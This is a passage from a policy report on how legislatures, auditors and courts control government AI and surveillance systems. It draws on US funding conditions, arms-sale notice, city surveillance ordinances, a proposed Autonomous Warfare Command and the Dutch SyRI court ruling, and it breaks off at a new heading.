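A default prohibition avoids this problem and gives each chamber nearly the same power. Using the model is already unlawful, and only a new statute can permit it. If the House refuses to pass that statute, it does not change anyone's legal position, so it does not need the President's signature. The *Chadha* rule applies to Congress, so it does not stop a city council from voting on police equipment.

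### What happened to the waiting period for arms sales

Arms exports provide fifty years of evidence on how notice with a waiting period works. The President must formally notify Congress 30 days before a large sale, or 15 days before a sale to a NATO member or certain other partners. Before *Chadha*, majorities in both chambers could block a sale without the President's agreement. Congress came close in 1981, when the House voted 301 to 111 to block a sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate voted 52 to 48 to allow it.

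In 1986 Congress brought the law into line with *Chadha* by requiring a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The Congressional Research Service's fact sheet on joint resolutions of disapproval (2022) counts 274 resolutions against arms sales since 1974. That total exaggerates the number of serious attempts, because many resolutions overlapped and few of the early ones left committee. *Arms Sales* (Kerr, 2024) reports that, as of August 2024, Congress had never blocked a sale by joint resolution.

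Notifying Congress did sometimes change an arms sale. In 1986 both chambers voted against sending missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed their resolution but dropped the Stinger missiles, the most controversial part of the sale. The Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override the veto then fell one vote short, and the rest of the sale went ahead. Giroti (2025) recounts this history in *Made in the U.S.A* and grants that strong bipartisan opposition is hard for a President to ignore.

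Presidents can also skip the wait by declaring an emergency, a term the statute does not define. President Trump did so in May 2019 to sell more than $8 billion of weapons to Saudi Arabia and its partners, citing tension with Iran. Some of the deals were for manufacturing that would not produce anything for years. Congress passed resolutions against the sales that summer, but he vetoed them. The Biden administration used the emergency clause for sales to Israel in 2023, and the Trump administration did so again in 2025.

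Officials can also avoid the duty to notify by keeping a sale small enough to fall below the threshold. Between January 2017 and 2020, the State Department approved 4,221 transfers below the threshold to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, worth more than $11 billion in total.

An agency could do the same with AI by splitting one deployment into a dozen pilots that each look too minor to report. A waiting-period law for AI would need a rule for counting related pilots together and a definition of emergency. It would also have to cover updates, because a model, unlike a missile, can change during a 30-day wait. Giroti wants Congress to approve certain arms sales by vote before they proceed, as two 2021 bills would have required. That would replace the waiting period with a default prohibition.

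### Facial recognition in Virginia and Vermont

In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local police from buying or using facial recognition, software that matches a face against stored photographs, unless a state statute expressly authorised it. No police chief, mayor or city council could approve the software. The rule did not apply to the state police.

Virginia's default prohibition lasted about a year. The legislature then passed a statute that let local and state police use facial recognition for listed purposes, but only with software that had scored at least 98 per cent for accuracy in tests by NIST. Police could not use it to track people in public in real time, and a match alone could not justify an arrest.

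Police had to ask for permission to use facial recognition and accepted terms in return. They had much less reason to do either while they could buy the software without asking. Opponents of the technology could still reasonably call the outcome a defeat. The Virginia case also weakens the objection that deadlock will stop every useful system, though a state legislature can often act faster than Congress.

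Vermont has kept most of its ban on police use of facial recognition. A 2020 law barred police from using the technology until the legislature authorised it, with a narrow exception linked to the state's rules on drones. In 2021 legislators also allowed its use in investigations of child sexual exploitation. People call the law a moratorium, but it has no end date, so the restrictions remain unless the legislature votes to change them.

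### City councils and police surveillance

American cities have the most experience with default prohibitions. Detroit police began using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract the city council had never approved. After years of protest, the council introduced an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys any new surveillance technology (*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, 2026).

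More than a dozen cities and counties have similar laws, almost all of which require an elected body to approve new tools, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a department first writes a report on the tool's uses, effects and governance. The city publishes the report, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and then votes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recommends this procedure as a model for government algorithms generally.

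Boston's surveillance ordinance covers funding, buying and using a tool, and a department must return to the council before putting an old tool to a new use, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Boston passes law requiring community control police surveillance*. The rule on new uses would suit general-purpose AI models well. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Oakland, California, requires the department to justify its proposal. The council must refuse unless it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that no less costly alternative would work.

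Councils seldom reject proposals outright. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022) covers the state's seven ordinances up to January 2022. Councils and boards had permanently rejected one proposal and sent several back for more analysis or changes to the draft policy. None had ordered police to stop using equipment they already owned. The fact sheet doesn't give the number of approvals needed to calculate a rejection rate. Few rejections could mean that councils defer to the police. They could also mean that departments drop their weakest ideas before a public hearing, which would be the law working as intended. The absence of any order to stop is more telling, because even councils with this power seem much less likely to halt a tool already in use than to block a new one.

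Some councils do very little with the power. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) found that seven of the 14 localities were actively overseeing surveillance and four were not. Two laws were too new to judge, and public documents were inconclusive about the last locality. The inactive places tended to be smaller, so their police may have had nothing to submit. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest, approving purchases or policies, requiring revisions and completing yearly reports. These results are six years old and measure whether officials followed the procedure, not whether police obeyed the limits.

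The evidence on police behaviour is thinner, but it shows several ways police can avoid council oversight. Chicago police bought phone-tracking devices partly with assets forfeited in drug cases, and this money did not pass through the council's budget process. Council members did not know about the devices for four years, until activists requested the records, according to *Local Police Surveillance* (2020), the full study behind Fidler's article. Suppliers often demand secrecy agreements, and Fidler found that only three of the 14 localities banned them. San Diego's 2022 ordinance exempts officers who serve on federal task forces, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022), an advocacy group that opposes the exemption.

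Some mayors have resisted giving councils this power. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the mayor vetoed an ordinance passed in 2017. Lawfare reported that the mayor's office in St. Louis proposed an executive order instead, arguing that accountability for surveillance should "rest firmly on the Mayor". But voters can hold a mayor accountable for a surveillance device only if they know the police have it.

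A public vote can quickly change a decision, as it did in San Francisco in 2022. A California law requires police to get their elected governing body's approval for military equipment. On 29 November, the city's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill people in extreme situations, for example by carrying explosives to an armed suspect. After protests, the board reversed itself on 6 December, at a second vote that is usually a formality, and barred lethal use while a committee reconsidered it. Officers would have controlled the robots remotely, so these were not autonomous weapons. If the police chief could have adopted the policy alone, opponents might have learned of it only after a robot had killed someone.

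### Notice of covert and military cyber operations

A public hearing would expose a secret operation, so Congress relies on notice to a few committees. Who runs an AI system determines which committee is told about it and when. This would apply, for example, to software that enters a foreign government's network and selects on its own which computers to disable.

If the Central Intelligence Agency runs the software and hides the American role, the operation is probably a covert action. Federal law (50 U.S.C. § 3093) ordinarily requires the President to inform the House and Senate intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the President may at first tell only eight members of Congress: the four party leaders and the senior member of each party on the two committees. The President must generally give notice before the operation begins (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026, *Democratic Accountability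 for Autonomous Systems*). The members can object in private, but the statute gives them no vote on the operation.

If the military's Cyber Command runs the same software, the operation may count as a traditional military activity, which section 3093 exempts. Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, on the armed forces, then requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" cyber operation. An operation is sensitive if it targets a terrorist group or a country that the United States is not openly fighting, and carries at least a medium risk of collateral damage, political retaliation, unwanted detection or a significant effect on intelligence. The Secretary may also include operations that don't meet the risk requirement.

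Section 396 separately requires notice within 48 hours after the military uses any cyber weapon that one of its departments has approved under international law. The committees also receive a quarterly briefing on all military activities in cyberspace, but the briefing does not replace the notice for sensitive operations (U.S. Code).

Sections 395 and 396 already set a 48-hour deadline for notifying Congress of many individual military cyber operations. Malik and colleagues overlook these sections and treat the quarterly briefing as the only notice required for such operations. The gap they describe between this briefing and the 48-hour notice required for raids and strikes on particular people is therefore smaller than they claim.

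Military notice comes after the operation, and neither section requires the Secretary to disclose whether software chose the targets. The deadline in section 395 runs from the operation, which is awkward for a program that might stay active in a network for months. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change oversight of some operations that prepare for a conventional attack, though Congress has since rewritten the definition.

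### The proposal for notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues proposed that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The duty would cover offensive systems that can start an operation without a person approving each engagement and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

The notice would confirm who had deployed and authorised the system, and that someone had reviewed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the intended targets and the foreseeable damage to others, but leave out the classified evidence. Committee members could then hold a closed session to question the officials who carried out the review, and publish a redacted summary. The questioning is meant to expose perfunctory reviews, because an official can easily write a false assurance but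 would struggle to answer detailed questions about a review that never happened.

The team then examined whether six existing bodies could lawfully receive such a notice. They concluded that at most one could.

| Body | Could it receive the notice today? | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes, for covert action | Military operations follow other rules |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | No | The committee and the Prime Minister must agree that an operation is not ongoing |
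| Australia's joint intelligence committee | No | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| France's parliamentary intelligence delegation | No | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany's parliamentary control panel | Not for military cyber forces | It oversees the intelligence services only, and the government can decline some requests |
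| India's Standing Committee on Defence | No | It has no legal right to classified briefings |

Some of the best-informed committees are thus among those the law most clearly keeps away from current operations. Malik and colleagues suggest that this was the original bargain, in which governments shared secrets if legislators did not second-guess operations in progress.

The finding rests on the team's reading of the statutes. To check it, they had a language model classify the same bodies in three separate runs, and in all three, only the American committees qualified. However, the model's individual scores exactly matched the team's only 53 per cent of the time, and the team acknowledges that the check cannot replace a second human reader. A specialist in German or French law might well classify those countries' bodies differently.

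The proposed remedy is adapted from Canada, where a minister can block a parliamentary committee from reviewing a current operation if the review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would still let ministers postpone a review, but the government would have to hand over the authorisation record within 72 hours regardless. Someone outside the executive would hold a record that ministers could not later deny or rewrite.

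An executive could evade an early version of the duty to notify legislators by never completing the internal finding that triggers it. The team therefore wants the deadline to run from the authorisation itself. Legislators might not use the information, since questioning officials in secret takes time and wins few votes. The notice could also arrive too late to prevent anything, because an autonomous cyber weapon may complete an attack within minutes, while the government would have three days to report authorising it.

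## How funding an AI system relates to permission to use it

Funding an AI system does not amount to permitting its use. Congress could give the disability agency $20 million for "fraud prevention technology" without deciding whether a model may withhold anyone's payment. It could also pass a law that allows automatic withholding but never fund the software. Still, legislators who dislike a government AI system often target its funding first, because Congress has to pass spending laws every year to keep agencies open and can attach conditions to them.

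### What an appropriation does

The Appropriations Clause of the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law". An agency with no appropriation that covers an AI system can't lawfully buy or run one, even if the President orders it to. A separate statute limits agencies to spending money on the purposes for which Congress provided it. Those purposes can be broad, so an agency with money to administer a benefit can usually buy whatever reasonably helps it do so, including a fraud-detection model, even if Congress never considered that model.

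The Antideficiency Act makes officials personally responsible for these limits. It forbids them from spending or committing money that Congress has not provided. An agency can suspend or dismiss an official who breaks this rule, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

Prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone under the Antideficiency Act. In 2014 the Defense Department moved five detainees from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a funding condition required. GAO concluded that the department had violated both the condition and the Act, but no court case followed. The Act probably has most of its effect earlier, when budget officers refuse to sign off on spending because a violation could damage their careers.

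### When money counts as permission

Officials sometimes argue that Congress approved an activity by paying for it. The Supreme Court took a strict view of that argument in *Ex parte Endo* (1944). During the Second World War, the government held Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen of Japanese descent, in a detention camp even though it conceded that she was loyal. Its lawyers pointed out that Congress had funded the agency that ran the camps after reports and hearings described how the agency worked.

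The Court accepted that Congress can ratify an activity through an appropriation, but the appropriation must "plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed". Congress had given the agency a lump sum for its whole programme and set nothing aside for detaining loyal citizens. The Court ordered Endo's release.

By that standard, the $20 million for fraud prevention technology would not authorise a model to withhold payments, even if the agency had told a committee about its plans. A budget line "for the automatic suspension of high-scoring claims" might do so. But *Endo* concerned a citizen's physical liberty, so a judge might ask for less precision when the government only wants to sort files.

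Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, funding a war does not by itself authorise it. A President who sends forces into hostilities must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. An appropriation counts as authorisation only if it specifically authorises the hostilities and states that it is meant to satisfy the Resolution.

The War Powers Resolution's rule that funding alone does not authorise military action failed its main test, the 78-day US bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. In April the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a measure to authorise the air campaign, so it failed. In May Congress passed emergency funding for the operation without stating, as the Resolution requires, that the money was meant to authorise it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded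 in December 2000 that this funding had authorised the bombing to continue past the Resolution's 60-day limit. It reasoned that Congress knew exactly what it was paying for, and that the Congress of 1973 could not dictate how a later Congress must express its approval.

The second half of that reasoning seems sound, since any Congress can depart from an old statute. The first half is weaker. A member who opposed the war could still vote to fund it because pilots were already flying, and the tied vote suggests that many did. A federal appeals court dismissed a suit by members of Congress over Kosovo without deciding who was right.

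An AI system could put legislators in a similar position. Once the disability agency has dismissed its examiners and relies on the fraud model, cutting the model's funding would delay payments to everyone, so a member of Congress who thinks the model is unlawful might still vote to fund it. Congress could provide in advance that an appropriation authorises an AI system only if it names the system and the use. The executive might still rely on the Kosovo reasoning, but only if a later Congress had knowingly funded that particular use.

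### Total Information Awareness

Congress once required that a data-analysis system be authorized and funded by name before the government could deploy it. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Total Information Awareness. Its researchers wanted to find terrorists by searching huge collections of everyday transactions, such as car rentals, visa applications and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals, for patterns that suggested an attack. Most of the data belonged to private companies and concerned ordinary Americans, according to *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program*, a history by the National Academies, the country's scientific advisory body.

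According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, the Senate voted for limits on 23 January 2003, and both chambers approved a slightly modified version three weeks later as part of a large spending bill. The text, in the U.S. Congress' *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*, treated research and deployment differently. Research money would stop after 90 days unless officials sent Congress a detailed report on the programme's spending, likely effectiveness and effect on civil liberties, or the President certified that a report was impracticable and that stopping would endanger national security.

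Before any federal agency could deploy any part of the programme or transfer it to another agency, the Secretary of Defense had to describe the intended use and data to Congress in detail. Congress then had to pass both a specific authorisation and a specific appropriation. The law exempted military operations abroad and foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not "United States persons", a term that includes permanent residents as well as citizens.

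The deployment rule forbade agencies to use the system regardless of funding, so it would have applied even to software they already owned or had received for free. It also covered successor programmes and components that the Pentagon had moved elsewhere. The rule was unusually well drafted for a default prohibition, but it may have been short-lived. The American Civil Liberties Union told legislators that the Defense Department expected the limit to expire at the end of the fiscal year.

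DARPA delivered the report in May 2003 and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, but Congress ended its public funding in September. Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the opposition, said "the lights are out". Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) reports that Wyden found another reason to persist when he learned that the programme included a website for betting on terrorist strikes.

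The wording was less final than Wyden's announcement. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) shows that legislators closed the DARPA office immediately and let only four groups of its projects continue at the agency, on subjects such as disease outbreaks and translation. But they exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence. They described these tools in a classified annex and funded them through the intelligence budget. Agencies could deploy them abroad, or against people who were not United States citizens. The earlier law had said "persons" rather than "citizens", so the new wording left permanent residents with less protection.

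Much of the research then moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency. The National Academies found that officials renamed key projects, apparently to conceal them, and kept funding them, often under the same contracts. This finding relied on documents and intelligence sources that the *National Journal* obtained.

Congress had expressly allowed some of this, so calling it evasion would be too simple. K.A. Taipale, a legal scholar whom the National Academies quote, called the end of the funding a likely "pyrrhic victory". Public debate faded while data mining continued at several agencies. Work also stopped on a "privacy appliance", a device meant to sit between analysts and private databases, hide identities and keep a permanent log of searches.

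That judgement may be too harsh, because nobody knows what a fully funded programme would have grown into. But the February law was better designed. It let research continue where Congress could watch it and barred use of the finished system until Congress voted on it. The September law ended the public programme and left oversight of the remaining work to committees that meet in secret.

### CAPPS II and Secure Flight

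In the same autumn, Congress took a different approach to airport security, funding the development of a passenger-screening system but withholding money for its deployment. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was building the system, CAPPS II, which would check each airline passenger's identity against commercial databases, search government and intelligence records, and label the passenger an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk. A passenger labeled unacceptable would get no boarding pass, and the system would alert the police.

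Section 519 of *108th Congress Public Law 90* barred TSA from spending money to deploy CAPPS II until GAO reported that the system met eight conditions. Passengers had to be able to appeal and correct errors. The databases could not produce a large number of false alarms, and TSA had to show that the system could accurately predict who was a threat. The system also needed an internal oversight board, safeguards against abuse, protection from hackers, oversight of its use, and a design that raised no specific privacy concerns.

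TSA could still test the system, but it could not use information from the tests to screen, delay or turn away any passenger. Without that limit, an agency could have launched a system nationwide and called it a test.

The Department of Homeland Security cancelled CAPPS II in August 2004 and replaced it with Secure Flight, a simpler system that mainly compared passengers' names with terrorist watch lists. Congress applied the existing conditions to Secure Flight and added two more, one on costs and one on states with unusual travel needs. GAO recorded these scores in its audits over six years.

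| GAO's assessment | System | Conditions met | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | CAPPS II | 1 of 8 | 7 not fully addressed |
| March 2005 | Secure Flight | 1 of 10 | 9 under way |
| Early January 2009 | Secure Flight | At most 5 of 10 | 5 not achieved |
| Late January 2009 | Secure Flight | 6 of 10 | 3 conditionally achieved, 1 not achieved |
| April 2009 | Secure Flight | 9 of 10 | 1 conditionally achieved |
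| April 2010 | Secure Flight | 10 of 10 | None |

The only condition that both GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) found TSA had met was having an internal oversight board. This is also the easiest condition to meet. Airlines had been slow to hand over passenger data for testing because of privacy concerns. In early 2006 TSA suspended development to rethink the programme, as GAO told Congress that year.

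The strongest evidence for using outside auditors comes from the review of Secure Flight in the winter of 2008–09. The department certified in September 2008 that the program met all ten conditions, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that auditors found five of them unmet. OMB's rules for high-impact AI do not require an auditor to agree before an agency uses a system it has declared compliant.

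GAO also applied the conditions somewhat flexibly. In late January 2009 it judged that TSA had done enough to begin initial operations, although only six conditions were fully met. When GAO (2010) accepted the last one, on cost and schedule estimates, TSA expected to finish taking over watch-list checks for domestic flights the following month. This was a sensible reading of the law, since a poor cost estimate does not endanger passengers, but it was not quite what Congress had written. *GAO moves the goalposts to “approve” Secure Flight*, by the privacy campaigners Papers, Please!, argued that the auditors had redefined the conditions before finding them met. That criticism had merit for absolute wording such as "no specific privacy concerns", which GAO tested by asking whether TSA had completed the relevant activities under federal guidelines.

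President George W. Bush did not accept that GAO's auditors could block deployment. In his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), he called the condition "advisory." He reasoned that GAO works for Congress, which under *INS v. Chadha* can control how the executive carries out a law only by passing another law. He repeated the objection in his *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2005* (2004).

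*Chadha* clearly supported him on another part of the 2003 law. According to the U.S. Congress' *United States Statutes at Large, Volume 117, 108th Congress, 1st Session*, the government could not spend $330 million on US-VISIT, a system for tracking foreign visitors, until two congressional committees approved its plan. This gave the committees a veto over spending, the kind of power the Court had struck down. The condition on CAPPS II is a closer case. In its favor, Congress could have refused the money altogether, and the condition relied on an auditor's factual findings rather than a vote. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the head of GAO may not carry out laws, because only Congress can remove that official. A safer clause would release the money only if the department itself certified the system, and would require GAO to publish its view of that certification.

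Delaying CAPPS II also had a drawback. TSA estimated that the older system selected 15 per cent of passengers for extra checks and expected CAPPS II to select between 1 and 3 per cent. If that forecast was right, millions of people stood in longer queues while the government worked on the software. But GAO's audits found that TSA had not shown that the system worked, so there is little reason to trust the forecast.

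The conditions applied only to deployment, so they did much less to control how Secure Flight changed afterwards. By the time GAO examined checkpoint data from 2012 to 2014, the programme had gone beyond matching names to lists and was assigning passengers to risk categories. CAPPS II had been controversial partly because it would have done the same.

### How agencies can get around a spending limit

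The passenger-screening clause worked partly because TSA needed large new sums for one identifiable system, Secure Flight, for which it had received $358 million by 2010. Many AI systems are cheaper and harder to identify in a budget.

Congress often gives agencies a lump sum for a broad purpose. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court refused to review an agency's decision to end a programme for disabled children that it had funded from such a sum. Congress had discussed the programme in committee reports but had not included it in the statute, and only the statute binds an agency. A committee report that asks the disability agency not to let its model withhold payments would not be binding either, although officials may comply because the same committee writes their next budget.

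Funds can also remain available after the Congress that approved them has ended. The Pentagon generally has two years to commit research funds and three years to commit procurement funds. A law passed in July 2025 gave it about $150 billion that stays available until September 2029. If Congress objects to an autonomous weapon in 2027, an earlier Congress might therefore have already funded it. Taking the money back would require a new statute, which the President could veto.

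Officials can sometimes move money between accounts. In 2019 Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than he wanted, and the Pentagon transferred $2.5 billion from other accounts to build more. The law bars transfers for items that Congress has denied, and lower courts ruled against this one. The Supreme Court let the spending go ahead while the case continued, because the challengers probably had no right to sue over the transfer law.

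A cheap subscription takes up very little of an agency's budget. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Halving an agency's software budget would not affect such a deal. It also would not stop the agency from using a model that it bought outright and runs on its own computers.

The wording of the clause matters more here than the amount of money. If Congress provides that "none of the funds" in any act may be used to operate a system, the ban also covers the salaries of the people who use it and the electricity for the servers, so it applies even if the model is free. To keep the agency from replacing the fraud model with a nearly identical one, Congress would also need to cover pilots, later versions and systems that do the same job under another name.

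Classified spending is the hardest for legislatures to control through budget votes, because most legislators cannot see what they are voting on and outsiders cannot tell whether officials have obeyed the limits.

A condition in a yearly spending law can lapse even if it is well drafted, because GAO and the courts presume that it ends with the fiscal year unless its wording makes it permanent. The 2003 homeland security law used permanent wording to require a question on customs forms about whether travellers had been near livestock. It did not use such wording for its conditions on CAPPS II, a passenger-screening system, so Congress had to keep renewing them. If Congress forgets to renew a condition or gives it up in negotiations, the system can go ahead.

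Still, a funding condition has one advantage over an ordinary ban, because Congress can put it in a spending bill that keeps the government open. To block a condition on the fraud model, the President would have to veto the whole bill and may then have to close agencies. The President could veto a separate ban without that risk.

### When the executive declines to spend

The executive can also refuse to spend money that Congress has provided, a practice called impoundment. After President Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programmes he opposed, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A President who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress, and may hold the money back for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't agree, the agency must make the money available. Presidents may delay spending for certain practical reasons,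 such as an unexpected change in circumstances, but not because they disagree with the policy.

GAO reports violations and can sue to release the money. In the Act's first fifty years it did so once.

The Trump administration has challenged this arrangement. Russell Vought, the budget director, has called the Act unconstitutional. During 2025 GAO found that the administration had unlawfully withheld money for electric vehicle chargers, libraries and preschool education, among other things. In late August the President asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so close to the end of the fiscal year that much of the money would expire before the 45 days were over. A district judge ordered the government to spend it. On 26 September the Supreme Court blocked that order for about $4 billion, finding that the government had shown enough at that early stage to support its argument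 that the Act prevents aid groups from bringing this kind of suit. The ruling was provisional and did not decide whether the tactic is lawful, but the money stayed unspent.

If other courts follow the same reasoning, enforcement would depend mainly on GAO and Congress. A President could then stop a funded AI system by waiting. Often even that would be unnecessary, because the Act controls spending, not use. The disability agency could buy the fraud model, as Congress intended, and leave it switched off. Changing suppliers is even easier. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, they could spend the same money on a competitor's.

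The power to withhold money may affect the people who check AI more than AI itself. The vacancies in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division show how a safeguard can formally exist while hardly anyone works on it, though GAO did not call them an impoundment and agencies leave posts empty for many ordinary reasons. If Congress rejects the proposed cut to the Pentagon's operational testing office, it will have to check whether the Pentagon spends the money.

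### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to bring drones and robots into use across the armed forces. Its planning team, Project Agincourt, aims to have it partly operational by 1 October 2027.

Reports differ on whether Hegseth needs Congress to create a new unified combatant command. Vincent writes that it requires authorisation by statute. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the President can establish the command under existing law (section 161 of Title 10) and must notify Congress within 60 days. The firm's reading fits the statute better and is consistent with President Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019. The Senate would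 still have to confirm the four-star commander.

Distinguishing the headquarters from the powers Hegseth wants for it resolves most of the disagreement. He has described "service-like authorities" modelled on those of Special Operations Command, which has its own budget and can buy its own equipment. Congress gave Special Operations Command those powers by statute, and the law firm thinks the new command may also need legislation. Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill would provide some of them. It would authorise a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, but with more limited buying powers than Hegseth proposed. The House bill has no such section.

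In its memo of 30 November, the planning team set 31 December as the date for discussing these powers with Congress and 7 January as the deadline for sending the President a nominee for commander. The team wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He can delegate only powers he already has. He might therefore be able to tell the Army and Navy to follow the command's advice when they buy drones, but he can't use delegation to appropriate money.

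The sums under discussion are enormous, and most of them are not yet money that anyone can spend.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Departmental Autonomous Warfighting Group, at its start in late 2025 | $225 million | Initial budget |
| The same group, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Pentagon request |
| Autonomy across the Pentagon, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Pentagon request |
| Uncrewed ships and other maritime systems, fiscal 2027 | More than $1 billion extra | In the Senate committee's bill |
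| Agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, 2025 | Up to $200 million each | Ceiling, not a promise to spend |

The Pentagon planned to turn the autonomous warfighting group into a command. The group's budget request is larger than the $52.8 billion request for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. The increase of more than 24,000 percent is a little misleading because the group was new and the armed services already had drone budgets. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the agreements with the four AI companies as evidence of the government's interest in military AI, but those agreements are tiny compared with the group's request.

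Even the extra money for ships would come from outside the defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee supports $1.15 trillion for national defence in fiscal 2027, but its bill only authorises that spending. President Trump wants $1.5 trillion. The difference roughly matches the $350 billion that Hegseth asked Congress to pass through reconciliation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without the usual 60 votes.

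The command's start-up money is supposed to come from the reconciliation bill, whose passage was already in doubt in October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). By early December reconciliation seemed to have reached a dead end, and support for the command in the annual defence bill also looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and will then control the reconciliation procedure, which was meant to avoid the need for their votes.

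Congress was preparing another stopgap spending bill. Such bills normally hold funding at the previous year's level and forbid new programmes. The White House asked for exceptions for munitions, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile defence system. Without an exception or a full-year appropriation, the autonomous warfighting group's funding would be closer to its previous $225 million than to $54.6 billion.

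The Pentagon might try to fill part of the gap with transfers. A rule bars it from funding items that Congress has denied, but the rule would be hard to apply because a bill that never reaches a vote is not clearly a denial. However, the Pentagon can move far less than $54 billion without a new law. A more likely outcome is a small headquarters that depends on drones the armed services buy from their own budgets. Greenberg Traurig expects most purchasing money to stay with the services anyway.

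Full funding would not settle which weapons the command may use. Under the reasoning in *Endo*, $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in general would not show that Congress had approved a drone that chooses human targets. The executive has little need to claim such approval today, because no statute generally forbids autonomous weapons. Such a drone would still need senior review under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whichever budget paid for it. But section 917 would let the command run operational tests on systems that it also helps to buy and sends into combat. The officials who approve a weapon could then end up relying on test results from the organisation that wants it.

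## Courts and regulators that can stop a government system

A spending condition can stop an agency from starting to use a fraud-detection model, but once the agency is using it to withhold payments, claimants may not be able to wait for the next budget. They can ask a court to rule that the agency has no legal right to use the model, or complain to a regulator with power over public bodies. Lawsuits ended a benefit-fraud system in Australia in 2019 and another in the Netherlands in 2020, both long after critics had identified the problems.

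### SyRI, the model that judges could not inspect

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) let Dutch public bodies combine their records to look for benefit and tax fraud. It gained a statutory basis in January 2014. A city and the tax office, for example, could ask the social affairs minister to run it on a neighbourhood.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI flagged people for possible fraud. A separate agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and awarded points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for rarer signs. If a score passed a preset threshold, government analysts received the person's name, removed apparent false alarms and sent the rest to the participating bodies as "risk reports". The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, housing and education.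 Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, although they could ask to see a register that kept each report for up to two years.

A coalition of civil society groups and two authors sued on 27 March 2018, and a trade union federation later joined them. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

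The judges agreed with the government that fraud was a pressing problem, that the state should use new technology against it, and that courts should show restraint when reviewing legislation. The government lost mainly because it kept the details of SyRI secret. It called SyRI a simple decision tree but would not show the court the risk model or the warning signs, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check that description or tell whether the model singled out people for being poor or having an immigrant background. No independent body reviewed a project before it began, and the committee that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

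The court ruled against the SyRI law, without finding that the system had wrongly accused anyone, because nobody outside the government could verify that the intrusion was justified. This reasoning could work well against a large AI model, since claimants would not need to prove how the model reached its answers.

The order was narrower than the coalition wanted. Under it, SyRI's legal basis no longer bound the successful organisations or the people they represented. The judges refused to make the government disclose its risk models, because a separate legal procedure existed for that. They also refused to make it destroy all the data it had collected, and they left in place a more general power for public bodies to share data.

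### What the Dutch government did next

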